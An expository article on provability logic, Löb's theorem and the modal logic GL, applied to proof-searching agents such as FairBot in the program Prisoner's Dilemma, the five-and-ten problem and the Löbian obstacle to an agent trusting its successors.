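# Provability logic and Löb's theorem as tools for analyzing self-referential agents

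## Agents that search for proofs about themselves

Provability logic is the branch of mathematical logic that studies what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. Its best-known principle is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. Researchers in game theory and in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized decision-makers, use both to work out what programs do when their decisions depend on proofs about themselves or each other. The standard example is a program called FairBot, which plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. It reads its opponent's source code and cooperates exactly when there is a proof that the opponent cooperates with it. These tools can be used to work out what FairBot does against a copy of itself.

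### The game between programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates (C) or defects (D). *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the following payoffs, with player 1's number first in each pair.

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1: D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the opponent does, a player who switches from C to D gains 1 unit and reduces the opponent's payoff by 2. Defection is therefore the better reply to either move, but if both players defect, each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated. This argument depends only on the order of the payoffs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for defecting against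 a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector.

The reasoning assumes that one player's choice has no influence on the other's. That assumption fails when the players are programs and each receives the other's source code as input before it outputs C or D. Some programs ignore the input, such as CooperateBot, which always returns C, and DefectBot, which always returns D. In the 1980s J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that uses it, cooperating if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defecting otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate, and no defector can exploit it. But if someone adds a comment to one copy's code, the two defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does.

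A less brittle program would respond to the opponent's behaviour, regardless of how the opponent's source code is written. The obvious way to do this is to simulate the opponent on one's own source code and copy the resulting move. This works against CooperateBot and DefectBot, but it never finishes against another simulator. Program X runs Y on X's code, Y runs X on Y's code, and so on, without any call returning a value. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe a way to avoid this in which each program cooperates outright with some small probability ε and simulates otherwise. The chain then stops with probability 1, after 1/ε runs on average, and the final program's cooperation is copied back up the chain. They favour simulation partly because it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of an opponent such as a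 large neural network.

FairBot uses proof instead. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a program that takes the source code of an opponent X and returns C if Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers, proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Otherwise it returns D. A proof can establish what a program outputs without running it, so FairBot may escape the regress.

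CooperateBot returns C on every input, and PA proves this in a few lines, so FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot. DefectBot never returns C, so if PA proves only truths, there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates with FairBot, and FairBot defects. The same argument shows that FairBot is *unexploitable*, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

When FairBot plays against its own copy, its definition seems to allow either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. If PA proves that FairBot cooperates with FairBot, both copies find the proof and cooperate, so the proved statement is true. If PA has no such proof, both copies defect, and PA has proved nothing false. Barasz and colleagues say that both outcomes "seem philosophically consistent".

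Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though most people who meet the puzzle expect them to defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put it to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks, using a version of FairBot that searches only proofs up to a fixed length. Around 95% guessed that the search would fail. The most common reason was a regress like the simulators'. They thought a proof that FairBot cooperates would have to show that FairBot proves that FairBot proves, and so on, which no finite proof could contain. By Löb's theorem, a finite proof does exist, but even stating the theorem requires translating programs and proofs into arithmetic.

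### Programs and proofs as numbers

The language of PA has a symbol for zero, a successor symbol that takes n to n + 1, symbols for addition, multiplication and equality, and the usual logical vocabulary. A few axioms define how successor, addition and multiplication behave. The others are instances of induction: for each formula φ(x), if φ(0) holds, and φ(x) implies φ(x + 1) for every x, then φ(x) holds for every x. There are infinitely many instances, one per formula, but a computer can check whether a given formula is one of them. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule such as modus ponens (from φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ), so a computer can also check whether a given list is a proof.

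PA's language has terms only for numbers, so Kurt Gödel gave formulas and proofs code numbers. In the coding described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*, the symbol "0" has number 1 and "=" has number 5. The formula 0 = 0 therefore becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1, whose terms are used as exponents of the first three primes: 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Because a number factors into primes in only one way, the sequence can be recovered from the code. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the sequence 1, 2. The successor symbol has number 2, so 18 codes PA's name for the number one. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it has a code number too. Logicians write ⌜φ⌝ for the code of φ.

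Programs can be represented in arithmetic in much the same way. For every computable function f there is a formula Γ(x, y) such that, for each particular input n, PA proves that f(n) is the only y that satisfies Γ(n, y). If f is the function that program X computes, and n is the code of program Y, then "X outputs C against Y" can be written as a sentence about numbers, abbreviated [X(Y) = C]. X and Y can be written in any programming languages, including two different ones.

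Barasz and colleagues define an agent as a formula with one free variable. Substituting agent Y's code number for the variable in agent X gives a sentence. X cooperates with Y if that sentence is true and defects if it is false. CooperateBot can be the formula x = x, which is true of everything, and DefectBot can be its negation.

What remains is the notion of proof itself. Since a computer can check proofs, "m is the code of a proof of the formula with code n" is a computable relation, and PA has a formula for it, Prf(m, n). The box abbreviates the claim that such a proof exists:

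□φ means ∃m Prf(m, ⌜φ⌝).

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes □φ from PA ⊢ φ. A mathematician uses PA ⊢ φ to state, from outside the theory, that a PA proof of φ exists. □φ is a sentence of arithmetic and can itself appear as a line in a PA proof. The two always agree in truth value, but PA needs □ to reason about a program whose behaviour depends on proofs.

### How FairBot refers to itself

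FairBot's code can refer to FairBot without circularity by using *quining*, a technique for writing a program that can reconstruct its own source. The program stores a template with a gap and fills the gap with a quotation of the template. For example, the Python line `s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)` prints itself exactly. A program that can print its own source can also pass that source to another program or search for proofs about it.

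The counterpart in arithmetic is the *diagonal lemma*. For any formula A(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that

PA ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

The proof also fills a template with its own description, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* gives it in full. Substituting a number into a formula is a mechanical operation, so PA can express it. Let B(x) be the formula "A is true of the code of the sentence that results from substituting x into the formula with code x". Let k be the code of B, and let D be the sentence B(k). By the definition of B, D is equivalent to the claim that A is true of the code of the sentence that results from substituting k into the formula with code k. That formula is B, so the resulting sentence is B(k), which is D. PA can verify each step, so it proves that D is equivalent to the claim that A is true of D's code.

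People often describe D as a sentence that attributes the property A to itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* warns against relying on this description, because the lemma shows only that D and A(⌜D⌝) provably have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning. Having the same truth value is enough for calculating what agents do.

FairBot needs a slightly more general lemma, since its formula must keep a slot open for the opponent. Critch proves one that serves: for any formula G(n, x) there is a formula ψ(x) such that PA proves ψ(x) ↔ G(⌜ψ⌝, x) for all x. Let G(n, x) be "PA proves the sentence that results from putting n into the formula with code x". The ψ that the lemma supplies is FairBot, FB for short, and for every agent X

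PA ⊢ [FB(X) = C] ↔ □[X(FB) = C].

When X is FairBot itself, this becomes

PA ⊢ [FB(FB) = C] ↔ □[FB(FB) = C].

So the puzzle about the two copies is about a single sentence of arithmetic that PA proves equivalent to its own provability.

### What PA can and cannot prove about itself

Löb singled out three facts about the box, now known as the derivability conditions. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives for PA, they are:

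- **If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ.** A proof of φ has a definite code number, and PA can verify by calculation that this number codes a proof of φ.
- **PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).** Write the proof of φ → ψ and the proof of φ one after the other, add one step of modus ponens, and the result is a proof of ψ.
- **PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.** The argument that any proof of φ can be turned into a proof of □φ is one that PA can itself carry out.

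The match between FairBot (FB) and CooperateBot (CB) illustrates them. PA proves [CB(FB) = C]. Hence PA proves □[CB(FB) = C], and by FairBot's defining equivalence PA proves [FB(CB) = C]. The rule that takes PA ⊢ φ to PA ⊢ □φ is different from the implication φ → □φ, which PA does not prove in general. PA also does not prove every instance of the reverse implication, □φ → φ, even though every instance is true if PA proves only truths.

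A theory is *sound* if every sentence it proves is true of the natural numbers. It is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation or, equivalently, if it does not prove ⊥, a trivially false sentence such as 0 = 1. The sentence ¬□⊥ therefore expresses the consistency of PA. Soundness implies consistency, but not the other way round. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that PA, if consistent, does not prove ¬□⊥, so adding the false axiom □⊥ to PA gives a theory that is consistent but unsound.

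This difference can lead FairBot to cooperate with an opponent that defects. Suppose FairBot searches for proofs in this enlarged theory and its opponent cooperates exactly when PA is inconsistent. The theory proves that the opponent cooperates, so FairBot cooperates. But PA is consistent, so the opponent defects. FairBot is safe only if the theory it relies on is sound, and work on these agents assumes that PA is sound.

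FairBot defects against DefectBot (DB), but PA does not prove that it does. PA refutes [DB(FB) = C], so by the derivability conditions it proves that □[DB(FB) = C] is equivalent to □⊥. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly when □[DB(FB) = C] holds, so [FB(DB) = C] is also equivalent to □⊥. A proof in PA that FairBot defects here would therefore give a proof in PA that PA is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

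To find evidence of a defection like this one, an agent must search for proofs in a stronger theory. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom ¬□⊥, and it proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA+2 instead adds ¬□□⊥ to PA. This axiom expresses the consistency of PA+1, because PA+1 is contradictory exactly when PA proves □⊥. In general, PA+n is PA with the axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥, where □ⁿ stands for n boxes, and PA+0 is PA. Each theory includes the ones before it, since PA proves □ⁿ⊥ → □ⁿ⁺¹⊥. If PA is sound, so are all the others, because □⊥ is then false, so PA does not prove it, so □□⊥ is also false, and so on.

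FairBot, as defined, cannot run on a real computer, because its move depends on whether a proof of any length exists. A computer can go through the proofs of PA one by one and stop when it finds the right one, but if there is none, the search never ends and the program never returns D. A better search method would not remove the problem, because no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether PA proves it. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, therefore describe their agents as consulting an oracle, an imaginary device that always answers such questions correctly. A version that runs on a real computer has to limit the length of the proofs it searches.

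People can still work out what the idealized agents do. For any two of the agents that LaVictoire and colleagues define, some PA+n proves how each plays against the other. Barasz and colleagues point out that this is not true of arbitrary formulas, since it is easy to construct a pair X and Y for which no PA+n proves either that X cooperates with Y or that X defects.

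## Löb's theorem and what it implies for agents

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked what follows when PA proves a sentence equivalent to its own provability, that is, when a sentence H satisfies

PA ⊢ H ↔ □H.

Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence H such that PA ⊢ H ↔ □H. The sentence [FB(FB) = C], which states that FairBot cooperates with its copy, is an example of such an H. Henkin's question grew out of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which concerns a sentence G such that PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. If PA proved G, then □G would be true and G would be false, so PA, being sound, does not prove G. Then ¬□G is true, and so is G. The same reasoning does not settle whether PA proves H. If PA proves H, then □H and H are both true, and if it does not, both are false, so either case is consistent with the equivalence.

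Martin Löb settled the question in 1955. PA proves every sentence of Henkin's kind, and this follows from a more general result, now called Löb's theorem:

If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

Henkin's sentence meets the condition because □H → H is one half of its defining equivalence. The converse of the theorem is trivial, since adding one step to a proof of φ gives a proof of □φ → φ. So PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ" for exactly the sentences φ that it proves.

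### The proof from a self-referential sentence

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Löb formulated the three derivability conditions in the same paper, replacing a more complicated list that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays drew up in 1939. In the proof below, *necessitation* is the step from PA ⊢ φ to PA ⊢ □φ, *distribution* is □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ), and *internal necessitation* is □φ → □□φ.

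Suppose that PA ⊢ □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma, applied to the formula "if PA proves the sentence with code x, then φ", gives a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. A short derivation then shows that PA ⊢ φ.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □φ → φ | assumption |
| 2 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | diagonal lemma |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | necessitation, from line 2 read left to right |
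| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | distribution, from line 3 |
| 5 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | distribution, from line 4 |
| 6 | □ψ → □□ψ | internal necessitation |
| 7 | □ψ → □φ | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □ψ → φ | lines 7 and 1 |
| 9 | ψ | line 8, and line 2 read right to left |
| 10 | □ψ | necessitation, from line 9 |
| 11 | φ | lines 8 and 10 |

Lines 2 to 7 hold for every φ. The proof uses the assumption only at line 8, to step from □φ to φ. No line depends on PA being sound, or even consistent.

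The derivation also shows why FairBot's search does not lead to the endless regress most people expect. One use of internal necessitation is enough because ψ refers to its own provability. No line nests boxes more than two deep, apart from any boxes inside φ.

Löb showed as well that PA can carry out this whole argument about itself:

PA ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

This formalized version is the characteristic axiom of the modal logic GL.

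### The proof from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem in a few lines. Let PA+¬φ be PA with ¬φ as an extra axiom. This theory is inconsistent exactly when PA proves φ. A contradiction derived from ¬φ gives a proof of φ by reductio, and a proof of φ contradicts the new axiom. This equivalence is provable in PA, so ¬□φ, which states that PA does not prove φ, also expresses the consistency of PA+¬φ.

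Now suppose again that PA ⊢ □φ → φ. By contraposition, PA ⊢ ¬φ → ¬□φ. So PA+¬φ proves ¬□φ, and therefore proves its own consistency. Gödel's theorem applies to PA+¬φ just as it does to PA, so PA+¬φ must be inconsistent, which means that PA proves φ.

Conversely, Löb's theorem implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. By Löb's theorem with ⊥ for φ, if PA proves □⊥ → ⊥, then PA proves ⊥. The formula □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which expresses the consistency of PA. So if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves ⊥. This derivation is not circular, because the eleven-line proof of Löb's theorem does not use Gödel's result.

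### Why the theorem is surprising

Someone who trusts PA will accept □φ → φ for any φ, without first checking whether PA proves φ. This seems modest, since accepting the implication doesn't commit them to φ. But by Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ only when it already proves φ, which makes the implication useless.

PA proves "if PA proves 1 + 1 = 2, then 1 + 1 = 2", but only because it proves 1 + 1 = 2. It does not prove "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", although this is true because PA has no proof of 0 = 1. PA also cannot prove the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, a true statement about colourings of finite sets, so it cannot prove "if PA proves the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, then the theorem is true".

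Löb's theorem requires PA to *prove* □φ → φ, and it is not enough for □φ → φ to be true. A common misreading turns the theorem into the single implication (□φ → φ) → φ. With ⊥ for φ, this implication becomes ¬□⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥ and therefore false.

The proof closely resembles Curry's paradox. Let C be the sentence "if C is true, then φ", where φ can be anything, such as "the moon is made of cheese". Suppose C is true. Then what C states holds, and since C is true, φ follows. So we have shown that if C is true, then φ. This is what C states, so C is true, and φ follows without the supposition.

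This argument cannot be carried out in PA because, as Alfred Tarski showed, no formula of arithmetic defines the set of true sentences of arithmetic. A formula does define the set of provable ones, and replacing "true" with "provable" in C gives ψ. But while "C is true" lets us infer C and therefore φ, □ψ gives us only □φ, as in line 7. If we assume □φ → φ, we can get from □φ to φ, and the rest of Curry's argument works. A sound theory never proves this assumption for a false φ, so there is no paradox.

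### Why FairBots cooperate

A two-line proof now shows that FairBot cooperates with its copy. By FairBot's definition, PA ⊢ □[FB(FB) = C] → [FB(FB) = C]. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ [FB(FB) = C]. Both copies find this proof and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who proved it in an unpublished draft.

Two copies of FairBot cooperate, even though mutual defection seemed just as consistent, because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate and defects by default. PA can therefore show that a proof of cooperation would lead to cooperation, but it has no matching implication for defection. Under the reverse rule, a program defects exactly when PA proves that its opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates. When this program meets its copy, PA proves that if there is a proof of defection, the program defects. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the program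 defects, so both copies defect.

The two-line proof relies on the two players being identical, since it treats their moves as one sentence. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a tidy accident and give another proof that does without it. Let FB₁ and FB₂ be two versions of FairBot written differently. Let A be the sentence [FB₁(FB₂) = C] and B the sentence [FB₂(FB₁) = C]. Then PA proves each of the following:

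1. □B → A and □A → B, from the definitions of the two programs.
2. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), by necessitation and distribution, since A ∧ B implies A and also implies B.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

This derivation doesn't depend on how either program is written, so the two may use different programming languages and different code numbers for formulas. It also uses only the fact that each program cooperates when there is a proof, so what the programs do when there is none makes no difference.

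FB₁ and FB₂ can cooperate even if they search different theories. Suppose FB₁ looks for proofs in PA with the false axiom □⊥, and FB₂ looks for proofs in PA+1, whose extra axiom is ¬□⊥. The two theories contradict each other, but both contain PA, so a PA proof of A ∧ B would give each program the proof it is looking for. PA can verify this, so it again proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). By Löb's theorem, PA then proves A ∧ B, and both programs cooperate. The false axiom makes FB₁ exploitable in other matches, but it does not prevent cooperation in this one.

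An earlier puzzle of Slepnev's, in the forum post *AI cooperation in practice*, uses a slightly different program. Each player looks for a proof that both players return the same output, and cooperates if it finds one. Slepnev wrote that he had studied the subject for only four days and that his proof was probably wrong or incomplete. He then published the details in the post, as Cousin it, and they follow Löb's argument step by step. Let A and B now stand for the cooperation of these two players. If PA proves A ↔ B, both players cooperate, so A ↔ B is true. PA can prove this implication, □(A ↔ B) → (A ↔ B). By Löb's theorem, PA then proves A ↔ B, so both players cooperate.

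A program that cooperates if and only if PA proves that its move matches its opponent's will defect against DefectBot, which always defects. Against DefectBot the moves match exactly when the program defects, so the program cooperates exactly when PA proves that it defects. A sound theory has no such proof, because finding it would make the program cooperate. The moves therefore match, but PA cannot prove it. One reader objected that the rule "cooperate if and only if our moves match" has no consistent solution here, because cooperating would make the moves differ and defecting would make them match. The objection would succeed if the program's choice depended on whether the moves match, but it depends on whether PA proves that they match.

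If there is no limit on the length of proofs, Slepnev's program is another form of FairBot, since it cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Let A be the sentence that the program cooperates with some opponent, and B the sentence that this opponent cooperates with it. The program cooperates exactly when PA proves A ↔ B, so PA ⊢ A ↔ □(A ↔ B). Suppose PA proves A ↔ B. By necessitation it proves □(A ↔ B), hence A, hence B. Conversely, suppose PA proves B. Then it proves □B. From □A and □B it can derive □(A ↔ B) and therefore A, so it proves □A → A. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A, and since it also proves B, it proves A ↔ B.

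### Proofs that make themselves true

In these matches, the programs make a sentence true by acting on its proof. In cousin_it's simplest example, which has no opponent, a program searches all proofs up to some very large length for a proof that it returns 1. If it finds one, it returns 1. Otherwise it does the same for 2 and then 3, and if all three searches fail, it returns 0. If the length limit is large enough, the program returns 1.

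A reader of the forum post asked why the same argument does not show that the program returns 2. It does not because the program searches for a proof that it returns 1 first. If it finds one, it returns 1 whatever else is provable, and it can establish this by inspecting its own code. A proof that it returns 2 does not guarantee that it returns 2, because the program would never reach that search if it had already found a proof for 1. Löb's theorem therefore applies only to the sentence about 1.

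Such a proof can also lead an agent to choose badly, as in the five-and-ten problem. An agent must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". The agent takes the $5 if PA proves P, since P seems to recommend this, and otherwise it takes the $10. Surprisingly, PA does prove P. If a proof of P exists, the agent takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the $10 and an implication with a false antecedent is true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P, and the agent takes the $5. The proof is valid, but the agent goes wrong by treating a true implication as a guide to what would happen if it took the $10. Benson-Tilsen (2014) analyses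 this problem under the name of spurious counterfactuals, in a model by Slepnev where an agent searches for proofs linking each of its actions to a payoff. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that receives its proofs from a malicious searcher. The agent checks each proof and acts only on valid ones, but the searcher can still choose a valid proof that leads it to a bad action. UDT is updateless decision theory, a proposal on which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen in advance.

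### The obstacle to self-trust

People who rely on a theory usually believe that whatever it proves is true. For PA, this belief amounts to the implications □φ → φ, one for each sentence φ. By Löb's theorem, PA proves such an implication only if it also proves φ, so an agent that reasons in PA cannot prove in general that its own conclusions are true.

Adding all these implications to PA as axioms gives a stronger theory, which is sound if PA is. An agent that reasons in the stronger theory can prove that PA's theorems are true. But Löb's theorem also applies to the stronger theory's own provability sentences. If a theory proved, for every φ, that φ is true if the theory itself proves φ, then by Löb's theorem it would prove every φ, including ⊥.

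Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), where they studied agents that build other agents. Suppose an agent has a goal G and takes an action only after proving, in some theory T, that the action achieves G. One of its options is to build a successor that uses the same theory and follows the same rule. The agent cannot check the successor's future actions one at a time, because the purpose of the successor is to work out things the agent has not. It has to argue in general that the successor will take an action b only if it has proved that b achieves G, and that b will therefore achieve G.

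Let b → G be the sentence "if the successor takes action b, then G comes about", and let □ stand for provability in T. The last step of the agent's reasoning needs

□(b → G) → (b → G)

for every action b that the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a given b only if T already proves b → G. The agent can approve the actions that it has checked for itself, but it cannot approve the successor on the ground that the successor reasons reliably. The problem does not depend on the successor being cleverer than its builder. It arises for an exact copy, and even for an agent that must justify leaving itself switched on, since its own later actions will also rest on proofs that it has not yet found.

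The agent does not escape this problem by assuming that its theory is consistent. Under that assumption, it would act whenever PA proves that *if PA is consistent*, the action achieves G. PA proves ¬□⊥ → χ exactly when PA+1 proves χ, so this agent in effect reasons in PA+1. To trust a successor with the same rule, it would have to prove that the theorems of PA+1 are true, and Löb's theorem holds for PA+1 too. Having the agent believe in its own soundness without proving it fails for the same reason. If the belief affects what the agent does, it works like an extra axiom, and the agent still has no grounds for trusting a successor that also relies on that axiom.

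An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. For example, we can start with PA, add the implications □φ → φ for PA, then add the corresponding implications for the resulting theory, and so on for a hundred steps. An agent that reasons in the last theory can approve a successor that reasons in the one before it. Each generation can then prove less than its parent, and after a hundred generations the agent reasons in PA and cannot approve a successor in this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give two constructions of infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes the constructions as clever but with "a nonstandard flavor". It suggests allowing the second agent to think but not to act. For a machine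 that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its source code it may rewrite.

The obstacle concerns agents that demand proof before they act. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents pass their properties on to their successors, but Demski and colleagues sketch some results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility.

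Another approach stays within logic but changes the rules for knowledge and belief so that Löb's theorem no longer follows. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, starts from the logics that philosophers and game theorists use for ideal reasoners, in which Kφ means that an agent knows φ and Bφ means that it believes φ. Löb's proof works for any operator that satisfies necessitation, distribution and internal necessitation, whether or not it stands for provability, as long as the language contains the self-referential sentence ψ. For knowledge, internal necessitation becomes Kφ → KKφ, meaning that if the agent knows φ, it knows that it knows φ. Philosophers call this *positive introspection*.

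The usual logics of knowledge include or imply positive introspection, and they have the axiom Kφ → φ because nobody can know a falsehood. By necessitation the agent knows Kφ → φ, so by Löb's theorem it knows φ, for every φ. The standard logic of belief assumes that the agent never believes a contradiction (B⊥ → ⊥), but not that its beliefs are true. By necessitation the agent believes B⊥ → ⊥, and Löb's theorem then yields B⊥, which makes the logic inconsistent. Banning self-referential sentences could protect these logics, but Ahrenbach rejects a ban because people understand such sentences and because logicians already define common knowledge by a self-referential condition: φ is common knowledge when φ is true and everybody knows that φ is common knowledge. This example supports his argument less than it seems to, because the condition puts no negation or "if" in front of the self-reference.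 The sentence ψ in Löb's proof refers to itself in the "if" part of an implication, and the proof depends on this.

Ahrenbach's own two logics drop positive introspection for both knowledge and belief. In its place, the stronger logic requires that an agent that believes φ not also believe that it doesn't know φ. The weaker logic requires only that the agent not *know* that it doesn't know φ. He gives a small model in which an agent believes "if I believe p, then p is true" but does not believe p. By Löb's theorem, an agent that reasons in PA and proves "if I can prove p, then p is true" must also prove p.

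Such an agent may believe something without believing that it believes it, and may know something without knowing that it knows it. For knowledge, giving up introspection is not enough to avoid paradox. Both logics keep the axiom Kφ → φ and the rule of necessitation, and these conflict if the language has a sentence κ equivalent to ¬Kκ. If the agent knew κ, then κ would be true, and so the agent would not know κ. Hence the agent does not know κ. But this is equivalent to κ, so κ is provable, and by necessitation the agent knows κ, which is a contradiction. This is a form of the knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960, and it does not depend on introspection. Ahrenbach's models avoid it only because they contain no sentence like κ. To admit the self-referential sentences he wants, he would also have to weaken the truth axiom or necessitation for knowledge.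 The argument does not apply to belief, since the logics do not assume that beliefs are true.

Avoiding Löb's theorem has another drawback for agents that play against each other. The proof that two FairBots cooperate uses the theorem, and an agent whose reasoning lacks internal necessitation cannot follow Löb's derivation. Ahrenbach leaves open whether agents that reason in his logics would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

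## The logic GL and why it describes provability exactly

The proofs about FairBot and its relatives use very little arithmetic. After the diagonal lemma gives the programs' defining equivalences, each step uses only ordinary propositional logic, a derivability condition or Löb's theorem. GL, a modal logic named after Gödel and Löb, consists of just these steps, so a calculation in GL involves no code numbers. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that GL's theorems include every general principle about provability that PA can prove and that can be written with boxes and propositional connectives.

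### Axioms and rules

Formulas of GL are built from propositional variables p, q, r, …, the constant ⊥, the connective → and the box □. The other connectives are abbreviations. For example, ¬A stands for A → ⊥. Similarly, ◇A stands for ¬□¬A. If □A means that PA proves A, then ◇A means that PA does not refute A, so A is consistent with PA.

GL has three kinds of axioms, for all formulas A and B:

- every propositional tautology, including ones that contain boxes, such as □p → □p
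- □(A → B) → (□A → □B), the distribution axiom
- □(□A → A) → □A, Löb's axiom

GL has two rules. Modus ponens derives B from A and A → B, and necessitation derives □A from a theorem A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Löb's axiom first appeared as a modal principle in a 1963 paper by Timothy Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which did not discuss arithmetic.

The axioms and rules of GL include two of Löb's derivability conditions, necessitation and distribution. The third, □p → □□p, is left out because it can be derived from these axioms and rules by applying Löb's axiom to p ∧ □p.

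| Line | GL proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □q → □p | necessitation and distribution, from q → p |
| 2 | p → (□q → q) | line 1, since p and □p together make q |
| 3 | □p → □(□q → q) | necessitation and distribution, from line 2 |
| 4 | □(□q → q) → □q | Löb's axiom |
| 5 | □q → □□p | necessitation and distribution, from q → □p |
| 6 | □p → □□p | lines 3, 4 and 5 |

GL lacks the formula □p → p for a different reason. Logics of knowledge include it, but adding it would make GL inconsistent. Necessitation would give □(□p → p), Löb's axiom would then give □p, and □p → p would give p. Since p could be any formula, GL would prove ⊥. The same steps show that if GL proves □A → A for a particular formula A, it also proves A, which is Löb's theorem for GL itself.

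Some theorems of GL look absurd if the box means knowledge or necessity. One is □◇A → □B, for any A and B, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem in modal form. It means that if PA proves that some sentence is consistent with PA, then PA proves everything. The derivation starts from ◇A → ¬□⊥, which holds because a theory that proves ⊥ also refutes A. So □◇A implies □¬□⊥, which is the same as □(□⊥ → ⊥). By Löb's axiom, this implies □⊥, which in turn implies □B.

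### From modal formulas to arithmetic

A translation f, which logicians also call a realization, assigns a sentence of arithmetic to each propositional variable. The choice of these sentences is free, and it fixes the translation of every other formula:

- f(⊥) is 0 = 1.
- f(A → B) is f(A) → f(B).
- f(□A) is ∃m Prf(m, ⌜f(A)⌝), the sentence stating that f(A) has a proof in PA.

For example, if f(p) is [FB(FB) = C], the formula p ↔ □p becomes FairBot's defining equivalence for the match against its copy.

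GL is *arithmetically sound*, which means that if GL proves A, then PA proves f(A) for every translation f. This holds because every line of a GL proof translates into a theorem of PA. PA proves the translation of every tautology. The distribution axiom translates into a derivability condition, and Löb's axiom translates into the formalized version of Löb's theorem, and PA proves both. PA's theorems are also closed under modus ponens and, by another derivability condition, under necessitation.

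Researchers can therefore prove a theorem once in GL and then substitute sentences about any agents. For instance, GL proves □(p ↔ □p) → □p, because □(p ↔ □p) implies □(□p → p), and Löb's axiom then gives □p. Substituting [FB(FB) = C] for p shows again that two FairBots cooperate, and the theorem also applies to every other Henkin sentence.

If a formula is not a theorem of GL, soundness does not settle whether PA proves all of its translations, since PA might prove some general principle about provability that cannot be derived in GL.

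### Solovay's completeness theorem

Solovay's theorem states that if PA proves f(A) for every translation f, then GL proves A. GL is also sound, so its theorems are exactly the formulas whose translations PA always proves. An algorithm can decide whether GL proves any given formula, although no algorithm can do the same for PA.

When GL does not prove A, the theorem guarantees only that PA fails to prove *some* translation of A. For example, GL does not prove □p, but PA proves its translation if f(p) is 0 = 0. A letterless sentence has no variables and so has only one translation, which PA does not prove if GL does not prove the sentence. This matters for agents because many agents' definitions reduce to letterless sentences.

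Solovay's proof starts from Krister Segerberg's 1971 result that if GL does not prove A, then A is false at the root of some finite diagram of worlds and arrows. The arrows are transitive and never form a loop, and □B is true at a world when B is true at every world its arrows lead to. Solovay's idea was to find sentences of arithmetic that are related to each other as the worlds are.

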